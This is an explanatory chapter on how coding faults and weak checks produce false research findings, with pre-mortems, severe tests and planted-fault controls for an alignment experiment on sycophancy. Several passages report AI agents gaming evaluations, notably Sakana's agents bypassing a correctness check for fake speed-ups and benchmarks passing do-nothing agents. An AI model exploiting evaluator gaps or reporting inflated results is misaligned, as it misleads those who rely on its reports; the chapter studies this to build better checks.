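Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, found the fault in 2019 while checking calculations for a study of compounds from cyanobacteria. His numbers did not match the group's existing ones. VICE's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* reports that he and other students then ran the code on their own computers and found that the answer depended on the operating system. Bhandari Neupane and colleagues (2019) described the fault in *Characterization of Leptazolines A–D* and published a corrected version of the code. Sean Gallagher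 of Ars Technica, quoted in *Distribution quote of the week*, wrote that the scripts gave correct results on Windows 10 and an older macOS, but were off by nearly 1% on Ubuntu and a newer macOS.

An error of 1% can matter when a chemist has to choose between similar structures, but nobody knows how many published structures the error affected. The 2014 protocol had 158 citations, and some news reports said that roughly that many studies were in doubt, but many papers cite a protocol without using its scripts. Rob Keyzers, a chemist whose work was among the 158, told VICE that his group had not used them. Where chemists did use the scripts, it is hard to tell from their papers whether the error affected the results, because they rarely state which operating system they used. The journal published an *Addendum* to the protocol in July 2020.

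The fault lasted five years. A user could have found it by shuffling the list of files and rerunning the script, because the order should not affect the answer. An agent that saves prompts and replies in separate files and matches them by position runs the same risk.

### A false assumption in working code

Code can also produce false findings when it works as its developers intended. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) showed this for brain imaging. Most of the problem was a statistical assumption, although the paper became famous for discovering a software bug.

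Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into thousands of small volumes and estimates activity in each. Researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring volumes that seem active, then test whether each cluster is larger than chance would produce. The result depends on how strongly noise in one volume correlates with noise in nearby volumes. The common software packages modelled this correlation as falling with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls more slowly, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the software estimated.

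Eklund and colleagues used scans of 499 healthy, resting people, divided the people into random groups, and looked for differences between the groups. They ran about three million of these analyses. Since no real differences existed, a method with the usual 5% error rate should have found one in about 5% of analyses. Some cluster methods found one in up to 70%.

During this work they also found a bug in AFNI, one of the three main packages. Its simulation searched a smaller image than it should have, which made large clusters look rarer than they were. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in 2015, after 15 years, but most of the false positives remained. The other two packages never had the bug.

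Coding bugs and false assumptions need different checks. A second programmer rewriting the analysis from scratch would probably have avoided AFNI's bug, but would have built in the same false assumption and got nearly the same false positives. Testing on simulated noise could also have missed the problem if the simulation followed the same bell-shaped curve. Eklund and colleagues found it because they used real scans that they knew contained no effect. In *JAMA*'s lung trial, by contrast, independent programming was a good remedy, and the Johns Hopkins team used it when they redid their analysis.

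The paper originally said its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies. That was roughly the number ever published, and many of them had not used the faulty methods. The journal later corrected the figure to "a number of". In a blog post, *Bibliometrics of Cluster Inference* (2016), Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster methods with the lenient settings that caused the worst error rates. Not all of those papers are wrong, since a strong effect would survive a stricter test.

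### Faults in machine-learning code

Faults in machine-learning programs are especially hard to notice because training tends to compensate for them. A model trained on slightly wrong inputs still improves, but less than it should, and nobody knows in advance what score it should reach.

Tanel Pärnamaa described a common example in *Using PyTorch + NumPy? You're making a mistake* (2021). Programs that train image models often make random changes to each picture, such as cropping it, to give the model more variety. To save time, several worker processes prepare the pictures in parallel. In PyTorch, a popular training library, each worker began as a copy of the main program and inherited the state of NumPy's random number generator. All the workers therefore drew the same random numbers and made the same changes.

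Pärnamaa downloaded more than 100,000 public projects that used PyTorch and selected those that combined the two libraries in this way and were simple enough to analyse automatically. Over 95% of these had the fault. PyTorch's developers changed the default behaviour later that year. The survey doesn't show how many published comparisons the fault changed. Printing the first few random numbers from each worker would have revealed it.

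Duplicated seeds could mislead the sycophancy agent more directly. Suppose it trains its winning variant five times to see how much the result varies, but a coding fault gives all five runs the same seed. The scores would be nearly identical, and the agent would conclude that the result was very stable.

A fault that became widely known in October 2024 affected the training of language models. When a batch of training examples is too large for a computer's memory, the program processes it in smaller pieces and adds up the results. This technique, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the training library Unsloth, explained in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) why several popular libraries gave a different result.

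The libraries calculated the average error per token (a word or part of a word) within each piece, then averaged the results. Suppose one piece contains 10 tokens with an average error of 4, and another contains 90 tokens with an average error of 2. The correct average over all 100 tokens is (10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2. The faulty calculation gives (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, because it counts each token in the short piece nine times as much as each token in the long one.

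This fault could easily distort work on sycophancy, where "Yes, you're right" is much shorter than a patient correction. Two training methods might give different results only because one used short replies and the other long ones, or because one needed more gradient accumulation to fit in memory. No well-known alignment finding seems to have been overturned because of this fault, but few people are likely to have rerun old experiments to check.

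The obvious test is to train on the same small batch twice, once whole and once in pieces, and compare the results. The pieces must contain different numbers of tokens, because the faulty formula gives the correct answer when the counts are equal, so the test would miss the fault.

Faults in evaluation code have caused more dramatic errors. In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist v2, announced a system of agents that rewrote programs for graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), by Lange, Prasad and colleagues, reported that some of the rewritten programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Within about a day, outside programmers found that some of the rewritten programs did not do the required calculation. One with a supposed huge speed-up was about three times slower than the standard version when it worked properly. Sakana acknowledged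 that its agents had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let them bypass the correctness check, and revised its claims.

This case combined a software fault with reward hacking. The developers had left a gap in the evaluator, and a process that searched for higher scores was likely to find it. They could have found it first by submitting a program that did nothing and checking that the evaluator rejected it.

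The same test works on evaluations of agents. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests whether agents can handle customer-service requests. In some tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, and the right response is to leave the company's database unchanged. On these tasks the scoring program passed any agent that changed nothing, including one that gave empty replies. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The benchmark had been public for about a year. This fault closely resembles the one in the invented example, which the sycophancy agent could rule out in seconds by scoring 200 empty replies.

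### How the known faults came to light

Most of these faults surfaced because a result surprised someone. Strand's follow-up contradicted her first study, Luo's numbers differed from his colleagues', and other laboratories' proteins did not fit Chang's structures. In a randomised experiment, Ferman and Finamor (2025, *There must be an error here!*) found that people were more likely to detect a coding error when it led to an unexpected result. Errors that support a researcher's hypothesis are therefore more likely to go undetected.

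This is a strong argument for choosing the checks before the results arrive. An agent that looks for bugs only after a disappointing score will fix the bugs that lowered its method's score and leave in place any that raised it.

The known cases are a selected sample, because someone had to find each fault and then make it public. Strand writes that she briefly considered telling no one. Famous papers attract more replication, and a reversed finding makes a better story than a result that shrinks by a tenth. The cases show which kinds of fault can change a conclusion, but not how often this happens in human or automated research.

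| Case | Fault | Effect on the conclusion | Time until discovery | Who found it | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Program reversed the sign of a difference | Wrong structures; five retractions | 5 years | Other laboratories | Run the program on a protein with a known structure |
| Chemistry scripts | File pairing depended on the operating system | Wrong NMR values; number of affected papers unknown | 5 years | A graduate student checking results | Shuffle the files and run again |
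| Lung-disease trial | Group codes swapped | Harm reported as benefit | About 10 months after publication | The trial team | Count patients by old and new code |
| Listening effort | Clock started early in the control condition | Slowing reported as speeding up | About a year | The first author | Simulate a key press with a fixed delay |
| Brain imaging | False assumption about noise, plus a bug in one package | Too many false positives; number of wrong papers unknown | 15 years for the bug | Statistical researchers | Compare random groups of resting scans |
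| Data loaders | Workers shared a random seed | Less varied training data; effect on findings unknown | Several years | Users of the library | Print each worker's random numbers |
| Gradient accumulation | Average of averages | Short texts given too much weight; effect on findings unknown | Several years | Users and library developers | Compare a whole batch with unequal pieces |
| Graphics-processor programs | Gap in the test of correctness | False speed-ups | About a day after publication | Outside programmers | Submit a program that does nothing |
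| τ-bench | Empty replies could pass | Inflated scores | About a year | Benchmark researchers | Score an agent that does nothing |

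## Pre-mortems: naming failures before the experiment

An agent choosing checks before the results arrive must first decide which failures to look for. One way is a pre-mortem, in which planners assume their project has failed and explain why. Business teams have used pre-mortems for about two decades. Psychologists have run a modest number of experiments on them, and several research groups have recently tried similar exercises with language models.

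### Klein's procedure

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2007) describes the steps of a pre-mortem. The team first hears the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. The leader asks each person for one reason, starting with the project manager, and keeps going round until the list is complete. Afterwards the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

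In one session about software for planning military air campaigns, a team member who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

Much of the benefit in that story was social. McDermott (2023), who took part in one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful and says the exercise got everyone talking. An agent that plans alone has no manager to offend, so a pre-mortem can help it only if assuming failure leads it to produce more or better explanations.

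Klein's question also needs a small change, because a failed project is usually obvious but a spurious success looks like a real one. The agent should assume that the experiment supported its claim and that the claim is false anyway.

### What the 30% figure measured

Klein supported his method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They examined "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Klein wrote that this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a later paper about helping clinic patients stop smoking, makes the stronger claim that the 30% is a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, not just the reasons for them.

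Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study did not measure accuracy, and nobody assessed whether the reasons were good.

Imagining oneself in the future doesn't seem to matter much either. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington varied the timing of the event and its certainty separately. Timing had little influence on people's explanations, but certainty had a strong influence. People gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, when the event was presented as certain. If the effect carries over to language models, an agent should give longer and more specific answers to "The claim is false. Explain how" than to "What might go wrong?"

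### Confidence and results

Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Collins reports that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown in one of five ways. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a pre-mortem as after listing pros and cons, or only cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. In an experiment with 53 students, *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that a pre-mortem similarly lowered confidence compared with imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups lost no more confidence than individuals, but a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

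Lower confidence is useful in someone who is overconfident, but it doesn't show that they have found the real problem. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failure became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. They also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An agent could likewise write "the benchmark was noisy" instead of "I chose the best of 20 scores".

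There is less evidence that pre-mortems produce better results. The experiment most relevant to failure-mode checks is Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes. It gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan for adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks, by brainstorming or by a pre-mortem. An expert panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored high on both, and they more often named the rare, severe problems that planners had missed in the real project the scenario was based on. This is a better test than counting reasons because the panel knew what had actually gone wrong, but the experiment had only about 20 teams.

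*Premortem light* (2016) measured performance directly. Forty-eight officer cadets worked in small teams on six field challenges. They used a short pre-mortem for three of the challenges and their usual way of checking plans for the other three. They made fewer errors with the pre-mortem and took no longer overall.

A team can list likely failures well and still change very little. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams through a year-long project. The teams named 17.8 reasons for failure on average, and a main theme was that their games were too complex, but few teams simplified them. Similarly, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied kept their designs after criticism. The failures an agent names in a pre-mortem therefore need to affect what it can claim.

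### Two related methods

Engineers have long used a more systematic procedure called failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, which the US military introduced in the 1940s. A team lists every component or step of a system and asks how each could fail, why, and what would follow. In the traditional version it then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiplies the ratings:

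Risk priority number = S × O × D

The sycophancy agent might rate a scoring program that mishandles empty replies at 9 × 3 × 9 = 243, because the fault could decide the winner and produces no error message. A training crash is more common but obvious, so it might get 5 × 6 × 1 = 30. The ratings are guesses, and their product can mislead, since a mild, frequent failure may score the same as a rare, disastrous one. The detection rating is still valuable because it directs attention to silent faults.

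FMEA would have suited most of the software faults that reversed published findings, such as Strand's clock, because each occurred in an identifiable step. It is less suited to failures in which every step works, such as when a model learns to contradict everyone. The training code and the scoring program may both have run correctly, and only the conclusion is wrong. A pre-mortem starts from the false conclusion and works backwards to its possible causes.

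"Consider the opposite" is a simpler instruction to give reasons why one's judgement might be mistaken. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* treats the pre-mortem as a modified version of it. The main difference is that a pre-mortem takes the failure as given, while "consider the opposite" leaves open whether the judgement is wrong. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hirt and Markman found similar benefits when people considered any other outcome, not just the opposite one. Considering other outcomes is often more useful for an experiment, because the rival explanation to "training reduced sycophancy" is usually that something else reduced it.

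### Whether language models foresee faults

Language models are overconfident both before and after they attempt a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chances of success, although most could tell better than chance which tasks they would complete. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents running Gemini put their chance of success at 77% after finishing tasks, but only 22% of attempts succeeded. Telling agents to look for bugs tended to give the most realistic estimates.

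*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for writing failures down first. Its agents carried out everyday requests in simulated apps. Before any action that would change the user's data, the agent stated what the action should achieve and listed specific ways the action could be wrong. It then looked for evidence about each one and acted only if it confirmed none of them. When splitting a dinner bill, for example, an agent might suspect that someone on the guest list never came, and search the messages for a cancellation.

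Oh and colleagues varied the question and the timing separately on 417 difficult tasks. The figures are the share of tasks the agent completed:

| Question to the agent | Suspicions fixed before testing | Suspicions formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong made almost no difference unless the agent committed to its suspicions first. Oh and colleagues attribute this to models that raise and check concerns at the same time, which tend to raise those they expect to dismiss easily. This supports preregistration, but the agent could settle most suspicions by looking something up, whereas a suspicion about an alignment result may take another experiment to settle.

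In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine-learning papers, used a model to plant one flaw in each, and asked other models whether the original or the flawed version was sounder. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly whichever version came first, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Wen and colleagues' agents, scored 43%. These figures probably understate the models' ability to spot ordinary flaws, because the researchers had removed the easiest pairs and human reviewers judged only about 86% of the items valid. But the models could find the flaw by comparing the two versions, and an agent reviewing its own plan has only one version to look at.

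When the models chose wrongly, it was often because the flawed design looked more specific, more transparent or more conventional. An agent that has just written a detailed, conventional plan may find it convincing for the same reasons.

Models also differ in how well they specify what would prove them wrong. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models write research proposals that named a falsifying result in advance. Blind comparisons of the proposals ranked the models consistently, mainly because some models proposed better tests and metrics. Nobody ran the experiments to see whether the tests would catch a false result. None of these studies shows how well an agent foresees faults in its own alignment experiments.

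### Six stories about the sycophancy result

Suppose the sycophancy agent has found its best variant and runs a pre-mortem before testing it again. It must assume that the variant does not make the model less sycophantic, and then explain the result. The untrained model gave in on 80 of the 200 prompts and the best variant on 66 (33%), so each explanation must account for a difference of 14 replies.

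1. The winner was lucky. None of the 20 variants changed how often the model gives way, and the agent picked the lowest of 20 noisy scores.
2. The test leaked into the training data. Forty of the 200 false beliefs also appeared in the training conversations, in different words. The untrained model went along with 16 of these and the winner with only 2, because it had learned those particular facts. On the other 160 prompts, both models gave way 64 times.
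3. The judge rewarded style. The language model that graded the replies treated a firm opening as disagreement. Fourteen of the winner's replies began by calling the belief a common misconception and ended by accepting it.
4. The model became disagreeable. Every user in the training data was wrong, so the model learned to contradict people. It now resists more false beliefs, but it also disputes true ones.
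5. The baseline was weak. The agent ran the trained variants with a standing instruction to be accurate and the untrained model without one. With the same instruction, the untrained model would also have scored 33%.
6. The scoring program had a bug. It counted empty replies as disagreement. The winner returned nothing for 35 prompts and gave way on 66 of the other 165, which is still 40%.

All six stories fit the reported score, so the agent cannot choose between them by looking at the score again. Each is specific enough to suggest something else to check, such as the overlap between two sets of beliefs or the number of empty replies. An agent that stopped after the first story would have blamed bad luck, as Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's participants did, and missed five possible faults in its own work.

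### Failures that nobody names

A pre-mortem list contains only the failures its writer could imagine, and the worst failures may be ones nobody imagined. Wen and colleagues, for example, predicted none of their agents' hacks. Omissions are especially hard to suspect. They were the most common error in Oh and colleagues' tests, and the team's method still left 16.1 required changes unmade per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for a competing method based on seeking confirmation.

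One reply is that a failure surprises people only once and can then go on the list. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and using other tools. They collected tasks on which an agent had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, had a model identify the planning errors that made the difference, and edited the results into three broad warnings, including one about failing to check an answer against every condition in the question. A critic then used the warnings to review new plans before the agent carried them out.

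On 165 tasks from a different benchmark, the original agent succeeded 46.1% of the time. Adding a critic without the warnings and letting the agent change plans midway raised this to 50.3%. Adding the warnings raised it to 58.2%, or 13 more tasks. The warnings came from experience on other datasets, so they weren't just a record of the answers to these tasks. A list for alignment experiments could begin with the known cases of seed picking, swapped labels and empty replies.

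Another reply is to ask critics who did not write the plan. The torpedo teams had no stake in the project and found problems that its real planners had overlooked, which suggests that outsiders can foresee some failures that seem "unforeseeable" to planners. A second copy of the same agent is less independent because it probably has many of the same blind spots. A different model, or a person who knows the subject, is more likely to notice something new.

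Both replies work better against mistakes than against cheating, because an agent that can read the list of known failures also knows which tricks a reviewer will look for.

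## Designing a check that can fail

Once an agent has named a failure, it needs a test that would expose that failure. Rescoring the sycophancy agent's best variant on the same 200 prompts would be a useless check, because all six stories predict a result of about 33% again.

### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for treating data as evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have passed a test that it would very probably have failed, or passed less well, if it were false. Mayo calls such a test severe. The repeat on the same prompts meets the first condition but not the second.

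Severity depends partly on how the agent arrived at the result. A drop from 40% to 33% is stronger evidence if the agent planned one variant and tested it than if it tried 20 and reported the best. Some Bayesian statisticians disagree because they compare hypotheses by a Bayes factor, the ratio of the observed data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another. This ratio stays the same however many variants the agent tried. Mayo argues that Bayes factors can therefore strongly support a claim that nobody has tried hard to refute.

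She also objects that a Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses someone chose to include. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the Bayes factor favoring "90% of swans are white" over it is infinite. But that one swan hardly tests the 90% figure. The sycophancy agent would make a similar mistake if it ruled out luck and concluded that training had worked, because the other five stories would still be possible.

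*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo's *Severe Testing* gives no general way to calculate how probable the data would be if a claim were false. For example, if training did not reduce sycophancy, an apparent reduction could come from a leak, a bug or a lenient judge, and each would produce different data. This is a serious problem for measuring severity in general, but it matters less for a failure-mode check, which tests for one named fault. The agent can often calculate how that fault would affect the data, or introduce it deliberately and observe the effect.

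### What a pass is worth

The sensitivity of a check is the probability that it raises an alarm when the fault is present. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises one when the fault is absent. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the fault is present even though the check passed:

P(fault | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the chance of a fault before the check, p, is 30% and the false-alarm rate, f, is 10%. If the sensitivity, s, is 80%, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 9%. If the sensitivity is 20%, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.24 / 0.87, or about 28%. If the sensitivity is 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate, the check passes equally often with and without the fault, so the chance stays at 30%.

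Adding more weak checks is a poor substitute for a sensitive one. Six independent checks for the same fault, each with 20% sensitivity, would still leave a 17% chance of a fault if all of them passed, and would raise at least one false alarm on 47% of sound results.

Mayo would not do this calculation, because she wants to know how well a claim has been tested, not how probable it is. The 30% starting probability is also a guess, but a check's sensitivity doesn't depend on it, so an agent can report the sensitivity and let readers supply a starting probability of their own.

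### The best of 20

The first story, luck, is easy to put into numbers. At a true rate of 40%, a score on 200 prompts has a standard error of

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

On average, the lowest of 20 independent scores is about 1.87 standard errors, or 6.5 points, below the true rate, so luck could produce almost all of the reported seven-point drop. A useless variant has only about a 2.5% chance of scoring 33% or lower, but the chance that at least one of 20 such variants scores that low is about 40%.

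The variants' errors are not fully independent, because all 20 started from the same model and answered the same prompts. If one variant fails on a prompt, others probably will too. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the expected advantage of the best variant would fall to about 4.6 points, which is still most of the reported gain.

To detect a true fall from 40% to 33% on new prompts, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the agent needs

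n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.07² ≈ 740 prompts for each model.

Power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. The formula treats the two models' prompts as separate samples, and the agent would usually need fewer if both models answered the same prompts. But 740 may be too few, because the seven-point estimate came from the highest-scoring of 20 variants and was probably inflated by luck. If the true improvement is four points, the agent needs about 2,300 prompts for each model.

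The example's original check used 1,000 new prompts and required the agent to withdraw the claim unless the winner was at least four points better. If the winner has no effect, it will pass by luck about 3% of the time, so the check's sensitivity is about 97%. If the true improvement is seven points, the agent will wrongly withdraw the claim about 8% of the time. If it is four points, the agent will withdraw the claim half the time, so the agent should decide in advance whether an improvement that small is worth claiming.

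The same check cannot distinguish the scoring bug from a real improvement of about seven points, because the bug would produce another false improvement of that size. The check would pass 92% of the time in either case.

### Tests for all six stories

The agent therefore needs other tests as well:

| Story | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The winner was lucky | Give 1,000 new prompts to the winner and the untrained model | The winner is less than 4 points better |
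| The test leaked | Search the training data for the beliefs in the new prompts, however worded, and remove any matches | The winner is less than 4 points better on the remaining prompts |
| The judge rewarded style | Have a person read 50 of the winner's replies that the judge marked as disagreement | Two or more accept the false belief |
| The model became disagreeable | Give both models 500 prompts in which the user is right | The winner disputes true beliefs at least 3 points more often |
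| The baseline was weak | Give the untrained model the same standing instruction | The winner is less than 4 points better |
| The scoring program had a bug | Score 200 empty replies | Any of them counts as disagreement |

The number of examples matters as much as the choice of test. In the story about style, the judge marked 134 of the winner's replies as disagreement, but 14 of these accepted the false belief. Someone who read ten of the 134 at random would miss all 14 about a third of the time, but reading 50 would turn up at least two of them 99% of the time. In the story about disagreeableness, suppose the untrained model disputes 5% of true beliefs and the winner disputes 10%. With 500 prompts for each model, the check would raise an alarm about 89% of the time.

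### A gate that missed large drops

The check that Chen and colleagues used to protect general abilities is not very sensitive. The evaluator tested each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score on one of these three sets lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

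When a model scores about 70% on 200 prompts, the interval extends more than six points either side. The two measured scores must therefore differ by about 13 points before the intervals separate, in line with Chen and colleagues' limit of roughly 11 to 13. If training lowered a model's true score from 70% to 60%, the gate would detect the drop only about a quarter of the time. If we had put the probability of such a drop at 30% before the check, a pass would lower it to about 24%.

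Instruction-following fell with all ten winning methods, which suggests that the gate missed real damage. If no method had any effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results were not fully independent, since several methods started from the same untrained model, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. The gate could not detect this pattern because it tested each method separately. The winning method against reward hacking also lost ten points on arithmetic and still passed.

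Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate rules out a collapse in a model's abilities but does not certify that they are unchanged. They kept it small because it had to run for every submitted method, which was reasonable during the search. After the search, they could have given the ten winners a larger test with a stricter rule, such as requiring evidence that any drop was smaller than five points. A method that did no damage would need about 1,300 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of passing. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt would usually reduce that number.

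### Negative controls

For a negative control, where the claimed effect should be absent, the sycophancy agent could train the model to prefer the firm reply in a random half of its training pairs and the yielding reply in the other half. If this training also reduces measured sycophancy by seven points, learning to hold firm does not explain the original reduction.

Researchers who study models' internal workings have used such controls for years. They train probes, small programs that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. High accuracy could mean that the model represents the property, or only that the probe is good at learning the task. To separate these explanations, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. One type of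 probe scored 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random labels, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about the language model. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%.

The control also complicated a comparison between two layers of the language model. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at labeling parts of speech, but probes on the second exceeded their own accuracy on the random-label task by a wider margin. Accuracy alone was therefore not enough to show which layer represented parts of speech better.

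A negative control can itself be badly designed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same label in Hewitt and Liang's control. The best way to do the control task is therefore to memorise the vocabulary, which makes it a different kind of task from the real one.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more precise control. Its probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so a probe could still use position to predict the shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes did better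 on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had learned more than position.

Another negative control replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied it to methods that explain which parts of an input influenced a network's output. If an explanation barely changes after the replacement, it cannot depend much on what the network learned.

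*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tried this on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. In many settings, features from random models had interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were slightly better for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

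Sparse autoencoders may still find something real despite both results. Heap and colleagues found that features from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, while those from random models did not. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. An agent that reported an interpretability score of 0.90 as a discovery would need to show that a random version scored much lower.

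### Positive controls and planted faults

As a positive control, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features and tested whether autoencoders could recover them. In a realistic setting, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, the 71% would have looked like success.

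A planted fault is the most useful positive control for a failure-mode check. The sycophancy agent could hide 20 reworded test beliefs in a copy of its training data and see how many its leak search finds. This gives a rough estimate of the sensitivity needed for Bayes' rule. If the search finds 18 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 68% to 99%. The agent should also run the search on clean data to measure false alarms.

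The result of a planted-fault test depends heavily on who plants the faults. *Verify, Don't Trust* (2026) describes an automated system for developing video-search models. Its checks blocked all ten planted faults and admitted all ten clean cases. But each fault was one its check was meant to block, and several of the checks were responses to earlier failures. The perfect score shows that the checks work as intended, but not how many other faults they would catch. For *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), a platform for chemical engineering, a separate agent session wrote 12 of the planted faults without seeing the rules they would be tested against.

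A check can perform much worse on faults designed independently of it. In one test of *EnvOS* (2026), an auditing system for agents that operate computers, a different model agent designed the cases. The system accepted 12 of 39 corrupted cases as clean and rejected 3 of 16 clean ones. The correct verdict was disputed for another 19, so even the labels for planted faults may need checking.

Sensitivity also varies from fault to fault. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) asked a language model to find planted flaws in programs that predict outcomes for patients. In one type of program, the model found a reversed effect of drowsiness in all three runs but missed a reversed effect of a visual disorder in all three. The visual disorder flaw changed predictions by about a quarter as much as the drowsiness flaw. Size doesn't fully explain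 the misses, because the model always found a similarly small flaw in another type of program. A simple audit script found all three flaws. An agent should therefore plant faults about as large as the one that would explain its result. For the sycophancy agent, that means a fault affecting 14 replies in 200.

### Ablations, baselines and reimplementation

Some checks, such as ablations, test the explanation for a result. An ablation removes one part of a method and measures how the result changes. If the best variant combines a new training objective with filtered data, the agent should train one version without the objective and another without the filtering. If removing the objective makes no difference, the agent can't credit the objective with the improvement. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, call a part that adds nothing a "superfluous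 cog" and note that researchers often leave out the ablation that would reveal it.

Ablations inside a model are harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction from a model's internal activity does not test whether the model needs the information that direction carries, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. An ablation that changes nothing could then mean either that the removed part is useless or that another part carries the same information.

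A fair baseline requires similar effort on both sides. The sycophancy agent tried 20 training variants, so it could also try 20 wordings of a standing instruction for the untrained model, then compare the best wording with the best training variant on new prompts. Leech and colleagues report that 79% of papers claiming that machine learning beats standard numerical methods for a class of equations used a weak baseline. They admit that "similar effort" is hard to define. Equal computing time and equal numbers of attempts can favour different methods.

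*VERDI* (Wu, Nie et al., 2026) uses a stricter comparison for agents that improve models of physical environments. The original and modified models share the same starting point, data, random seeds and evaluator, and the agents cannot edit the evaluator. A change counts as an improvement only if the lower end of the confidence interval exceeds a minimum set in advance. Every other protected measure must also stay within its limits, so a large gain on the main score cannot make up for breaking one of those limits.

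Reimplementation, or writing the analysis again independently, is good at catching swapped labels and similar slips, but two programmers can make the same false assumption, as the brain-imaging case showed. The new program also needs testing. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes an audit of evaluation programs in which a new version had to reproduce the official score digit for digit before the researchers used it. They also had a second model reclassify 70 faulty outputs from written rules. Its classifications matched the original program's on 40 of 42 mechanical errors, such as numbers out of range, but on only 2 of 28 errors that required interpretation. A second implementation of the sycophancy score would probably match the first on empty replies but might differ on polite evasions.

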